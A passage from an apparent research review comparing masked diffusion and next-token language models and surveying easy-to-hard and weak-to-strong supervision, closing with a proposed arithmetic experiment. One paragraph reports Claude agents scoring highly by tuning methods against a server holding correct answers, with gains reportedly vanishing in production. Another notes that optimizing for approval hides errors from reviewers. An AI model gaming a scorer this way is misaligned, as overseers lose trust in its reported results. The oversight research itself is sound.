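With up to 16 passes, adding a little masked diffusion made no real difference to left-to-right performance. But when the models used context on both sides, those that had spent between 1/256 and 1/16 of their training on masked diffusion did substantially better than those that had spent all of it there. For more than 32 passes, Samuel and Charpentier recommend choosing $\alpha$ so that the next-token loss accounts for about 16 of them.

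The large gain at 128 passes has the same weakness as the crossover, since these next-token models also had a weight decay of 0.1. Dropout might have recovered some of the lost performance without a second objective. For continuous diffusion, *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a next-token loss made training much more stable and, with the right weighting, improved the diffusion part of the model.

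None of these experiments tested the mixed models on problems harder than the ones they were trained on. Such a test would be worth running, because a small share of masked training might be enough to teach a model to use a rule in several directions.

### Why masked diffusion learns language slowly

When text is plentiful, masked diffusion performs worse than next-token training because the words that best predict a given word are usually close to it. A next-token model always has access to the words just before its target, while the context available in masked diffusion depends on the masking rate. Both neighbours of a masked word are hidden 81 percent of the time at a masking rate of 90 percent, and 1 percent of the time at a rate of 10 percent.

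Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the problem is the missing neighbouring words or the number of possible orders. They trained one model from left to right, a second in a fixed shuffled order, and a third in a new random order each time. The second model had no more predictions to learn than the first, but it did much worse, about as badly as the third. For ordinary text, the number of orders seems to matter less than whether the order keeps nearby words available.

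They also found that both extremes of the masking range waste training. When every token is hidden, a model can only guess words according to how common they are. Their model had learned to do this after 10,000 of its million training steps, so it learned nothing new from later examples of this kind.

Masking very few tokens wastes computation because the model processes a whole text to practise one or two predictions. Hong and colleagues compared the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) from masking 32 of 128 tokens at once with the sum of the 32 gradients from masking each one alone. The cosine similarity was 0.976, where 1 means an identical direction. One pass with 32 masked tokens therefore trains the model in almost the same way as 32 passes with one masked token each.

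Their remedy is to draw most masking rates from around 50 percent. Models trained this way reached the same fit 1.8 to 3.9 times faster than standard models, depending on the dataset. It isn't clear that this would help with multi-step problems, since a similar narrow range lowered school mathematics scores in Huang and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

There may also be a trade-off between learning quickly from fresh text and avoiding memorization of repeated text. Huang and Mirzasoleiman argued that unpredictable blanks discourage memorization. If that also holds for language, some of the examples that slow masked diffusion on fresh text could reduce memorization when the text repeats.

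The best objective also depends on the structure of the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the objectives on Sudoku and on in-context linear regression, where a model must infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Standard masked diffusion beat next-token training on Sudoku but could not reliably learn the regression task. A hybrid called Jigsaw, which writes each block of tokens from left to right but chooses which block to write next, trained as stably as the next-token model on regression and still performed well on Sudoku.

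### Left-to-right decoding of a diffusion model

Choosing the order freely is a large part of what makes masked diffusion good at Sudoku, so one might expect the same on mathematics and code. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, tested this by running the same diffusion models in different orders. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

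$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50 percent. A benchmark's score is the average pass@$k$ over its problems.

The table gives results for the instruction-following version of LLaDA. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. "Confidence" means the model chose its own order within blocks of 32 tokens.

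| Benchmark | Confidence, pass@1 | Left to right, pass@1 | Confidence, pass@128 | Left to right, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |

Confidence decoding is slightly to moderately better with one attempt, but left-to-right decoding solves more problems on every benchmark with 128 attempts. With that many attempts, a model may reach the right number on a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, which is largest on the two code benchmarks. Code has to pass several tests, so faulty reasoning is less likely to succeed there.

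Ni, Wang and colleagues trace the difference to words such as "therefore" and "since", where a solution could go in several directions. Confidence decoding tends to skip these words and fill in easier ones further on. By the time it returns, the later text already determines which word fits. Left-to-right decoding fills in these words before the text that follows, so repeated attempts produce more varied approaches. With 1,024 attempts per problem, 21.3 percent of HumanEval problems were solvable only with left-to-right decoding and 0.6 percent only with confidence decoding.

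The difference remained at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices more random, and under the gap rule that worked well on Sudoku. Fully random order did about as well as confidence decoding over 128 attempts but far worse on the first attempt, scoring 12.4 percent on HumanEval.

The order of generation also affects further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. This training raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 78.6 to 89.1 percent when the model generated its attempts from left to right, but only to 82.2 percent when it used a fixed random order.

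These results weaken the idea that free ordering would make diffusion models better at mathematics and code in general. They don't favour next-token *training*, because all the models were trained with masked diffusion. The advantage at 128 attempts is more useful when there is a way to recognize a correct answer. When nobody can check the answer, the first attempt matters more, and confidence decoding does better on the first attempt.

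### Large diffusion models in late 2026

The survey by Kuleshov and colleagues, from October 2026, describes three families of diffusion language models whose weights are public:

| Family | Parameters | Corruption | Block length in tokens | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8–100 billion | masking | 32 | from scratch |
| Gemma Diffusion | 26 billion | uniform noise | 256 | a Gemma next-token model |
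| Nemotron Diffusion | 3–35 billion | masking | 16 | Mistral and Nemotron next-token models |

Some diffusion models are commercial, such as Inception's Mercury 2. The main attraction of diffusion models is speed, since they can write thousands of tokens per second. Kuleshov and colleagues expect this to make reinforcement learning and long reasoning cheaper. The speed could also allow more attempts at a hard problem.

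All three families use block diffusion, so they choose the generation order only within a block. The LLaDA entry needs qualifying because Hong and colleagues list its 100-billion-parameter version among the models that developers converted from next-token models.

It is unclear whether diffusion models trained from scratch could compete with next-token models at the largest scales. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, question the 16-fold compute estimate for masked diffusion. They point out that the study behind it assumed the loss could reach zero and used the same batch size and learning rate at every scale. After tuning both settings and training a uniform-noise model with 10 billion parameters, they predict that diffusion could match or beat next-token training at large scale. They also found that, for a given amount of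 compute, uniform noise works best with a larger model and less data than masking does, which could suit it to a limited supply of text. But they warn that their loss values are not directly comparable with those of next-token models, so the prediction is tentative.

### Why these scores do not measure extrapolation

Validation loss, the average loss on text held out from training, mostly reflects ordinary text because the hardest problems make up a tiny share of the tokens. A model could lower it by predicting common phrases better without improving on those problems.

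Accuracy can improve even while loss gets worse. Ni, Liu and colleagues found that next-token models kept getting better at multiple-choice questions after their validation loss had started to rise. This is possible because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer has the lowest loss. If the correct answer's loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the best wrong answer's rises from 1.9 to 3.5, the model switches from the wrong answer to the correct one, even though it gives the correct answer a lower probability than before.

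Benchmark accuracy is closer to what people care about, but it doesn't separate extrapolation from other kinds of improvement. A higher score on HellaSwag or MMLU may come from knowing more facts or recognizing more phrases. GSM8K's training problems are similar in difficulty to its test problems, and *The Flexibility Trap* used them for reinforcement learning. With web-scale training data, researchers usually don't know whether a test problem is harder than anything in the training data. An average score can also hide failures on hard cases, as LLaDA's near-perfect results on ordinary sums hid its errors on long carry chains.

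The data-constrained experiments could test easy-to-hard generalization with a fairly small change. Researchers could add generated problems with a known maximum difficulty to the training text, such as sums with carry chains of at most three columns, and remove harder ones from the rest of the text. They could then train models on both objectives for different numbers of passes, tuning dropout and weight decay for each, and report accuracy separately for each chain length beyond three. If masked diffusion did better only on chains of three or fewer, it would be learning more from limited data but not extrapolating further than next-token training.

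## Supervising hard tasks with easy or weak labels

People who can't reliably solve a hard problem can still try to train a model to solve it in two ways. In easy-to-hard generalization, they give the model correct labels for easier problems and hope that what it learns carries over. In weak-to-strong generalization, they label the hard problems as well as they can and hope that the model becomes more accurate than its labels. The first method gives the model no labels for hard problems, while the second gives it some wrong ones, whose errors may follow a pattern that the model can learn. Changing the training objective could help with one of these weaknesses but not the other.

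### Two measures of success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured easy-to-hard generalization by the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

Each $A$ is a model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of the hard questions right without training, 54 percent after training on easy questions and 60 percent after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions then adds 14 points and training on hard ones adds 20, so the SGR is 14/20, or 70 percent.

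For weak labels, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $A_{\text{student}}$ is the accuracy of a stronger model trained on the supervisor's labels, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of the same stronger model trained on correct labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 percent. A student reached 60.7 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58 percent. A larger student reached a higher accuracy, 64.2 percent, but its PGR was only 42 percent because its ceiling was 74.9 percent.

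A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor, while an SGR of zero means that it is no better than it was before training. Suppose a supervisor scores 60 percent, the strong model scores 70 percent both before and after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The PGR is 50 percent even though training did not improve the model's score, whereas the SGR is zero. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their baseline for this reason.

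### The founding experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained larger language models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller ones. On 22 sets of language questions, the students nearly always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of the same student trained on correct labels. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, and the share recovered fell as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20 percent.

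A modified loss helped a great deal on the language questions. If $f$ is the probability the student gives to "correct" and $f_w$ is the supervisor's, the student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat{f},$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, a supervisor at 0.3 and a student that leans towards "correct", the target is 0.825, so the student largely keeps its own opinion. This raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. It works only if the student's own answers are already better than the supervisor's.

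Hase and colleagues studied correct labels on easy questions. In their main experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt of Meta's Llama-2 70B without changing its parameters. The questions came from school science, high school and college science, trivia that requires combining several facts, and school mathematics. Across several human measures of difficulty, such as grade level and number of reasoning steps, easy examples recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap. When they assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, or had twice as many wrong labels, easy training data was often the better choice.

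These percentages are imprecise, especially for the trivia questions, where the SGR was 0.72 with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.93. That range includes both no benefit and more than full recovery. For science questions sorted by grade, the interval was plus or minus 0.10. A high SGR can also accompany low accuracy. The model solved fewer than 30 percent of the hard school mathematics problems, regardless of how difficult the examples were. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, the SGR fell from 74 percent with eighth-grade examples to 57 percent with third-grade ones.

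Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used easy labels to train a reward model, which judges answers. They divided MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained the reward model on easy problems to recognize correct solution steps, then used it to score attempts at problems of every level. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5 percent of the 500 test problems when its answers were chosen by voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, with votes weighted by these scores. Unweighted voting over 256 attempts gave 43 to 46 percent, depending on the training data. The weighting helped most on the hard problems.

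Using the judge as a training signal helped much less on hard problems. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on the easy problems but only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent on the hard ones, or about three more problems out of some 260. Another run, trained only on easy questions, ended with the same two scores. The overall gain, from 28.8 to 34.0 percent, therefore came almost entirely from the easy problems, the kind people had labelled.

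### What counts as hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were much less optimistic. They took difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models to each set of questions, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

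$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model succeeds 73 percent of the time if its ability is one unit above a question's difficulty, and 12 percent of the time if its ability is two units below. Fitting this formula to all the answers gives each question a difficulty score. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten bins, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains were mostly in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. In distant bins, some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

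Human and model-based ratings often disagree about which questions are hard. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. If the two kinds of rating were unrelated, "easy" and "hard" training sets chosen by people would contain the same mix of difficulty for the model. Training on either would then have the same effect, and the SGR would be 100 percent without any extrapolation. Hase and colleagues' human ratings did track difficulty for the model to some extent, since accuracy fell on the questions people found harder, but some of their high SGR scores may come from overlap in difficulty between the easy and hard sets.

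Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast within one paper. They ranked chess puzzles by how often people fail them. Models trained on the easy puzzles improved on average but did no better than untrained models on the hardest ones. Training on easy language questions, with difficulty ranked by GPT-4, worked very well, but they warn that noise in the rankings may have made this result look better than it was.

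Different definitions of difficulty can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and still found strong transfer. Part of it probably comes from how each group measured success. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the untrained model, whereas the SGR divides that gain by the gain from training on hard data. On the school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any bin, while Hase and colleagues found an SGR near 100 percent. Both can be true if training on hard questions also adds little. Kordi and colleagues also used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so a few examples could bring out less additional ability. Questions that thousands of models get wrong may have wrong answer keys, so the results from Kordi and colleagues' hardest bin probably understate generalization somewhat.

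How hard a problem is for people determines which labels they can provide, and how hard it is for the model determines how far the model has to extrapolate from those labels. An experiment should therefore include test problems that are hard for both people and the model.

### Later work on scarce and faulty labels

How a model trains on easy problems can determine whether it improves on hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 planning problems of limited complexity. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on more complex problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Transfer was much harder when the test presented the same procedure in a different form.

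Labels may even be unnecessary when a pretrained model already has the relevant knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method with no human labels matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that such methods, and easy-to-hard ones, can elicit the wrong property. For example, if a statement's political slant is more prominent in the model than its truth, training may elicit the slant instead. Both kinds of method also had trouble with unbalanced training sets and questions with no answer, so earlier tests on datasets without these problems may have overstated how well the methods work.

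In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that the difficulty of the training problems barely mattered when a student model wrote its own solutions and a teacher model assessed every token. The student reached nearly the same final accuracy whether it trained only on problems the teacher solved in all four attempts, only on problems the teacher solved in none, or on a random sample. Even grade-school problems gave more than 80 percent of the usual gain. The method depends on having a teacher that is better than the student, and people lack such a teacher for the hardest tasks. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, training lowered the student's science score below its starting point.

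AI agents have also searched for better weak-to-strong methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small Qwen models. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents could submit their methods to a server that scored them using correct answers. Such a server would not be available for a task that nobody can grade, and a method tuned to one score may not work elsewhere.

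No published study appears to have compared next-token and masked diffusion models trained on easy or weak labels. The closest work is by EleutherAI, an open research group, which repeated the weak-to-strong test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a next-token model, as the student throughout. EleutherAI tried three alternatives to the standard loss function, and none was convincingly better.

### Starting from a different pretrained model

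The objective could first affect supervision through the pretrained model. The argument has two premises:

1. Denoising pretraining gives a model a version of the rule that works on harder problems than the version from next-token pretraining.
2. Training on easy labels brings out that version of the rule and does not replace it with something narrower.

If both are true, the model trained with denoising should solve more of the hard problems.

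The evidence for the first premise varies by task. Masked diffusion did better on the harder Sudoku puzzles, though the models also differed in how they ordered the digits. It also led on sums with more carries, but resampling the training data removed most of that lead. Next-token training over whole sentences worked better for forming English questions. All of these models were small, and each was trained on one task. For models trained on general text, the known advantage of masked diffusion is that it learns more from repeated data, and nobody has shown that this advantage extends to harder problems.

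The second premise has some support. Hase and colleagues believe that easy examples work because they draw on knowledge the model already has, and a few examples in a prompt are unlikely to have taught it college science. Differences in pretraining can survive later training. In the BigScience comparison, for example, masked pretraining gave the best results after fine-tuning on many tasks. But fine-tuning can also teach something much narrower. LLaDA learned to answer one wording of a question about parents but failed on another.

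Researchers might test the argument with less compute by converting a next-token model into a diffusion model. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models with their converted versions. The converted models largely kept the original computation on tasks that depend mostly on the preceding text, but much of the computation moved to earlier layers when all parts of the answer constrain each other. Changing the objective can therefore change how a model solves a problem, but a converted model keeps much of what it learned from next-token training, so it can't represent a model trained only on denoising.

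The SGR alone could hide a real benefit of diffusion models. Suppose next-token models score 40 percent on hard problems with no training, 50 after training on easy problems and 52 after training on hard ones, while diffusion models score 46, 58 and 61. The SGR is 83 percent for the next-token models and 80 percent for the diffusion models, but the diffusion models score 8 points higher after training on easy problems, so the comparison has to include accuracy too.

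### Changing the fine-tuning loss

The choice of objective could also matter when the model trains on the labels. A denoising objective can mask parts of both the question and the answer, so one labelled sum such as `3 + 4 = 7` gives practice at subtraction as well as addition. This extra practice might make better use of scarce labels and lead the model to a rule that holds on harder problems.

The amount of extra practice depends on the length of the label. A worked solution has many tokens to hide, but many of the tasks in weak-to-strong experiments have a one-word label such as "correct". Hiding that word gives the same exercise as ordinary training, and hiding words of the question mostly gives practice at language. That practice may still help. Burns and colleagues first trained their students to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, and this raised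 the PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The conversations may have contained text by stronger models, which could account for some of the gain. This step used the next-token objective, and replacing it with masked diffusion would be a simple experiment.

The argument has a more basic problem when labels are wrong. Denoising training rewards the model for restoring the original text, including any wrong labels in it. Because neither loss distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones, the example `3 + 4 = 8` trains a denoising model to put 8 in the blank, just as it trains a next-token model to write 8 at the end.

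More generally, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the supervisor gives label $y$ to question $x$. The average penalty for predicting the label is

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is lowest when $p_\theta = q$. Masked diffusion includes this same prediction among its many others. With unlimited data, a perfect learner would therefore copy the supervisor under either objective, and the PGR would be zero. Any benefit has to come from the way a real network falls short of a perfect copy.

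Whether a student model copies a weak supervisor's errors depends partly on whether those errors are random or systematic. If a supervisor writes 8 for `3 + 4` in a random 30 percent of cases, the best prediction is still 7, with a probability of 0.7, and a model that gives its most probable answer is always right. But if a supervisor follows a carry for only three columns and then drops it, it writes 10000 for 19999 + 00001 instead of 20000, and makes the same mistake on every such sum. A model can learn "drop the carry after three columns" as a rule, and training with masks in every position would give it thorough practice at applying that rule. The student's accuracy on easy sums would not reveal the mistake, because the supervisor is right on sums with short carries.

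Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by training students on label sets with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students reproduced few of the random errors but copied errors they could easily predict. In the extreme case, where the supervisor's label appeared in the prompt, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the loss that lets students keep their own predictions.

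If masking discourages memorization, it could help against random label errors. But Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and rephrased questions when training on weak labels, and found no significant improvement. They did not tune these methods fully, and their larger students were already poor at copying supervisors' errors, so the methods may have had little room to help. If the errors are systematic, a method that finds rules faster might also find the supervisor's mistaken rule faster.

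### Changing the judge

Finally, denoising could train the model that judges answers. Sun and colleagues' results support the idea that a judge can generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than a model that has to produce the answers. They don't imply that a denoising judge would generalize better than a next-token one. A judge reads the complete answer before scoring it, so it can use every token even with causal attention. Seeing context on both sides therefore helps less in judging an answer than in filling a blank.

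Denoising can produce useful scores. Much of the success of draft refinement on Sudoku depended on them. But the test puzzles were no harder than the training puzzles, and IRED sometimes scored an invalid board better than the true solution.

A judge becomes less useful as problems get harder, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 10 percent of a model's attempts are right, half of the accepted answers are correct. If only 1 percent are right, about 8 percent of the accepted answers are correct, because wrong answers are much more common. If every attempt is wrong, a better judge can't help. A comparison of judges should therefore give each one the same attempts, so that differences between the models that wrote the attempts don't affect the result.

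Training against a judge adds another risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that optimizing for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Optimizing for the approval of a model that learned to judge from people's labels should have the same effect, whatever the model's training objective.

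### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below. It uses addition because researchers can compute every answer and control the difficulty. It can build on the controlled comparisons by Prabhudesai and colleagues and in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The diffusion model in the latter had an extra component that supplied information about how much of the text was masked. The new experiment can leave this component out.

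Researchers would train small models from scratch on general text mixed with simple arithmetic, after removing every sum in which a carry passes through more than three columns. They would then fine-tune the models on easy sums and vary each stage separately:

| Stage | Settings to compare |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | next-token; masked diffusion |
| Fine-tuning | next-token; masks on the answer only; masks on question and answer |
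| Judge | none; next-token; masked |
| Mix of easy sums | as generated; resampled to include more carries |
| Labels | correct, on easy sums only; faulty, on hard sums |

Pairing each pretraining objective with each fine-tuning loss shows where an advantage comes from. If masked pretraining helps regardless of the fine-tuning loss, the pretrained model is responsible. If only fine-tuning with masks on the question helps, the likely cause is practice at running the rule backwards. At least part of the comparison would need models with the same type of attention under both objectives.

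The resampled mix controls for the effect of the data. If masked diffusion does better than next-token training on the ordinary mix but not on the resampled one, people with few labels can keep their next-token model and get the benefit by changing the data.

A separate team should hold the answers to the hard sums and score each final model once. The people training the models would choose the training length, dropout, weight decay and decoding order using only easy sums, as they would have to if nobody could solve the hard ones. This separation matters because a model can be almost perfect on ordinary sums and still fail on nearly every long carry chain. After the final scoring, the researchers could test the settings they had rejected to see whether any did better on the hard sums.

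At test time, every model should get the same number of arithmetic operations. A next-token model can reuse work from earlier tokens, so one of its steps takes less computation than a full pass of a diffusion model, and it could use the difference to make more attempts or write out intermediate steps. Both kinds of model should be tested with the units digit first and again with it last, and neither should be given the length of the answer. The main result would be accuracy at each chain length beyond three, reported alongside the SGR.

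For the faulty labels, one supervisor would make random mistakes and another would drop every carry after three columns. Both would be wrong equally often. Besides the PGR, the researchers should count how often the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. A denoising objective that helped only with random mistakes would be useful for careless labelling but not when people share a misunderstanding.

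The experiment needs many runs. If the spread between runs is similar to the 9.9 points that Kuo and colleagues found on longer additions, the difference between two averages of 30 runs each would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is small enough to detect a gap of five or six points, but not two.

A positive result on addition would justify repeating the test on Sudoku, where no single decoding order works, and then on tasks closer to the intended use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for work that people can't grade: tasks that only experts can grade, and research questions whose answers appeared after the model's training data ends. For the first kind, non-experts could supply the easy or faulty labels while experts held back the answers to the hard cases. The non-experts' labels would contain real human mistakes, which may be easier or harder for a model to copy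 than dropped carries.
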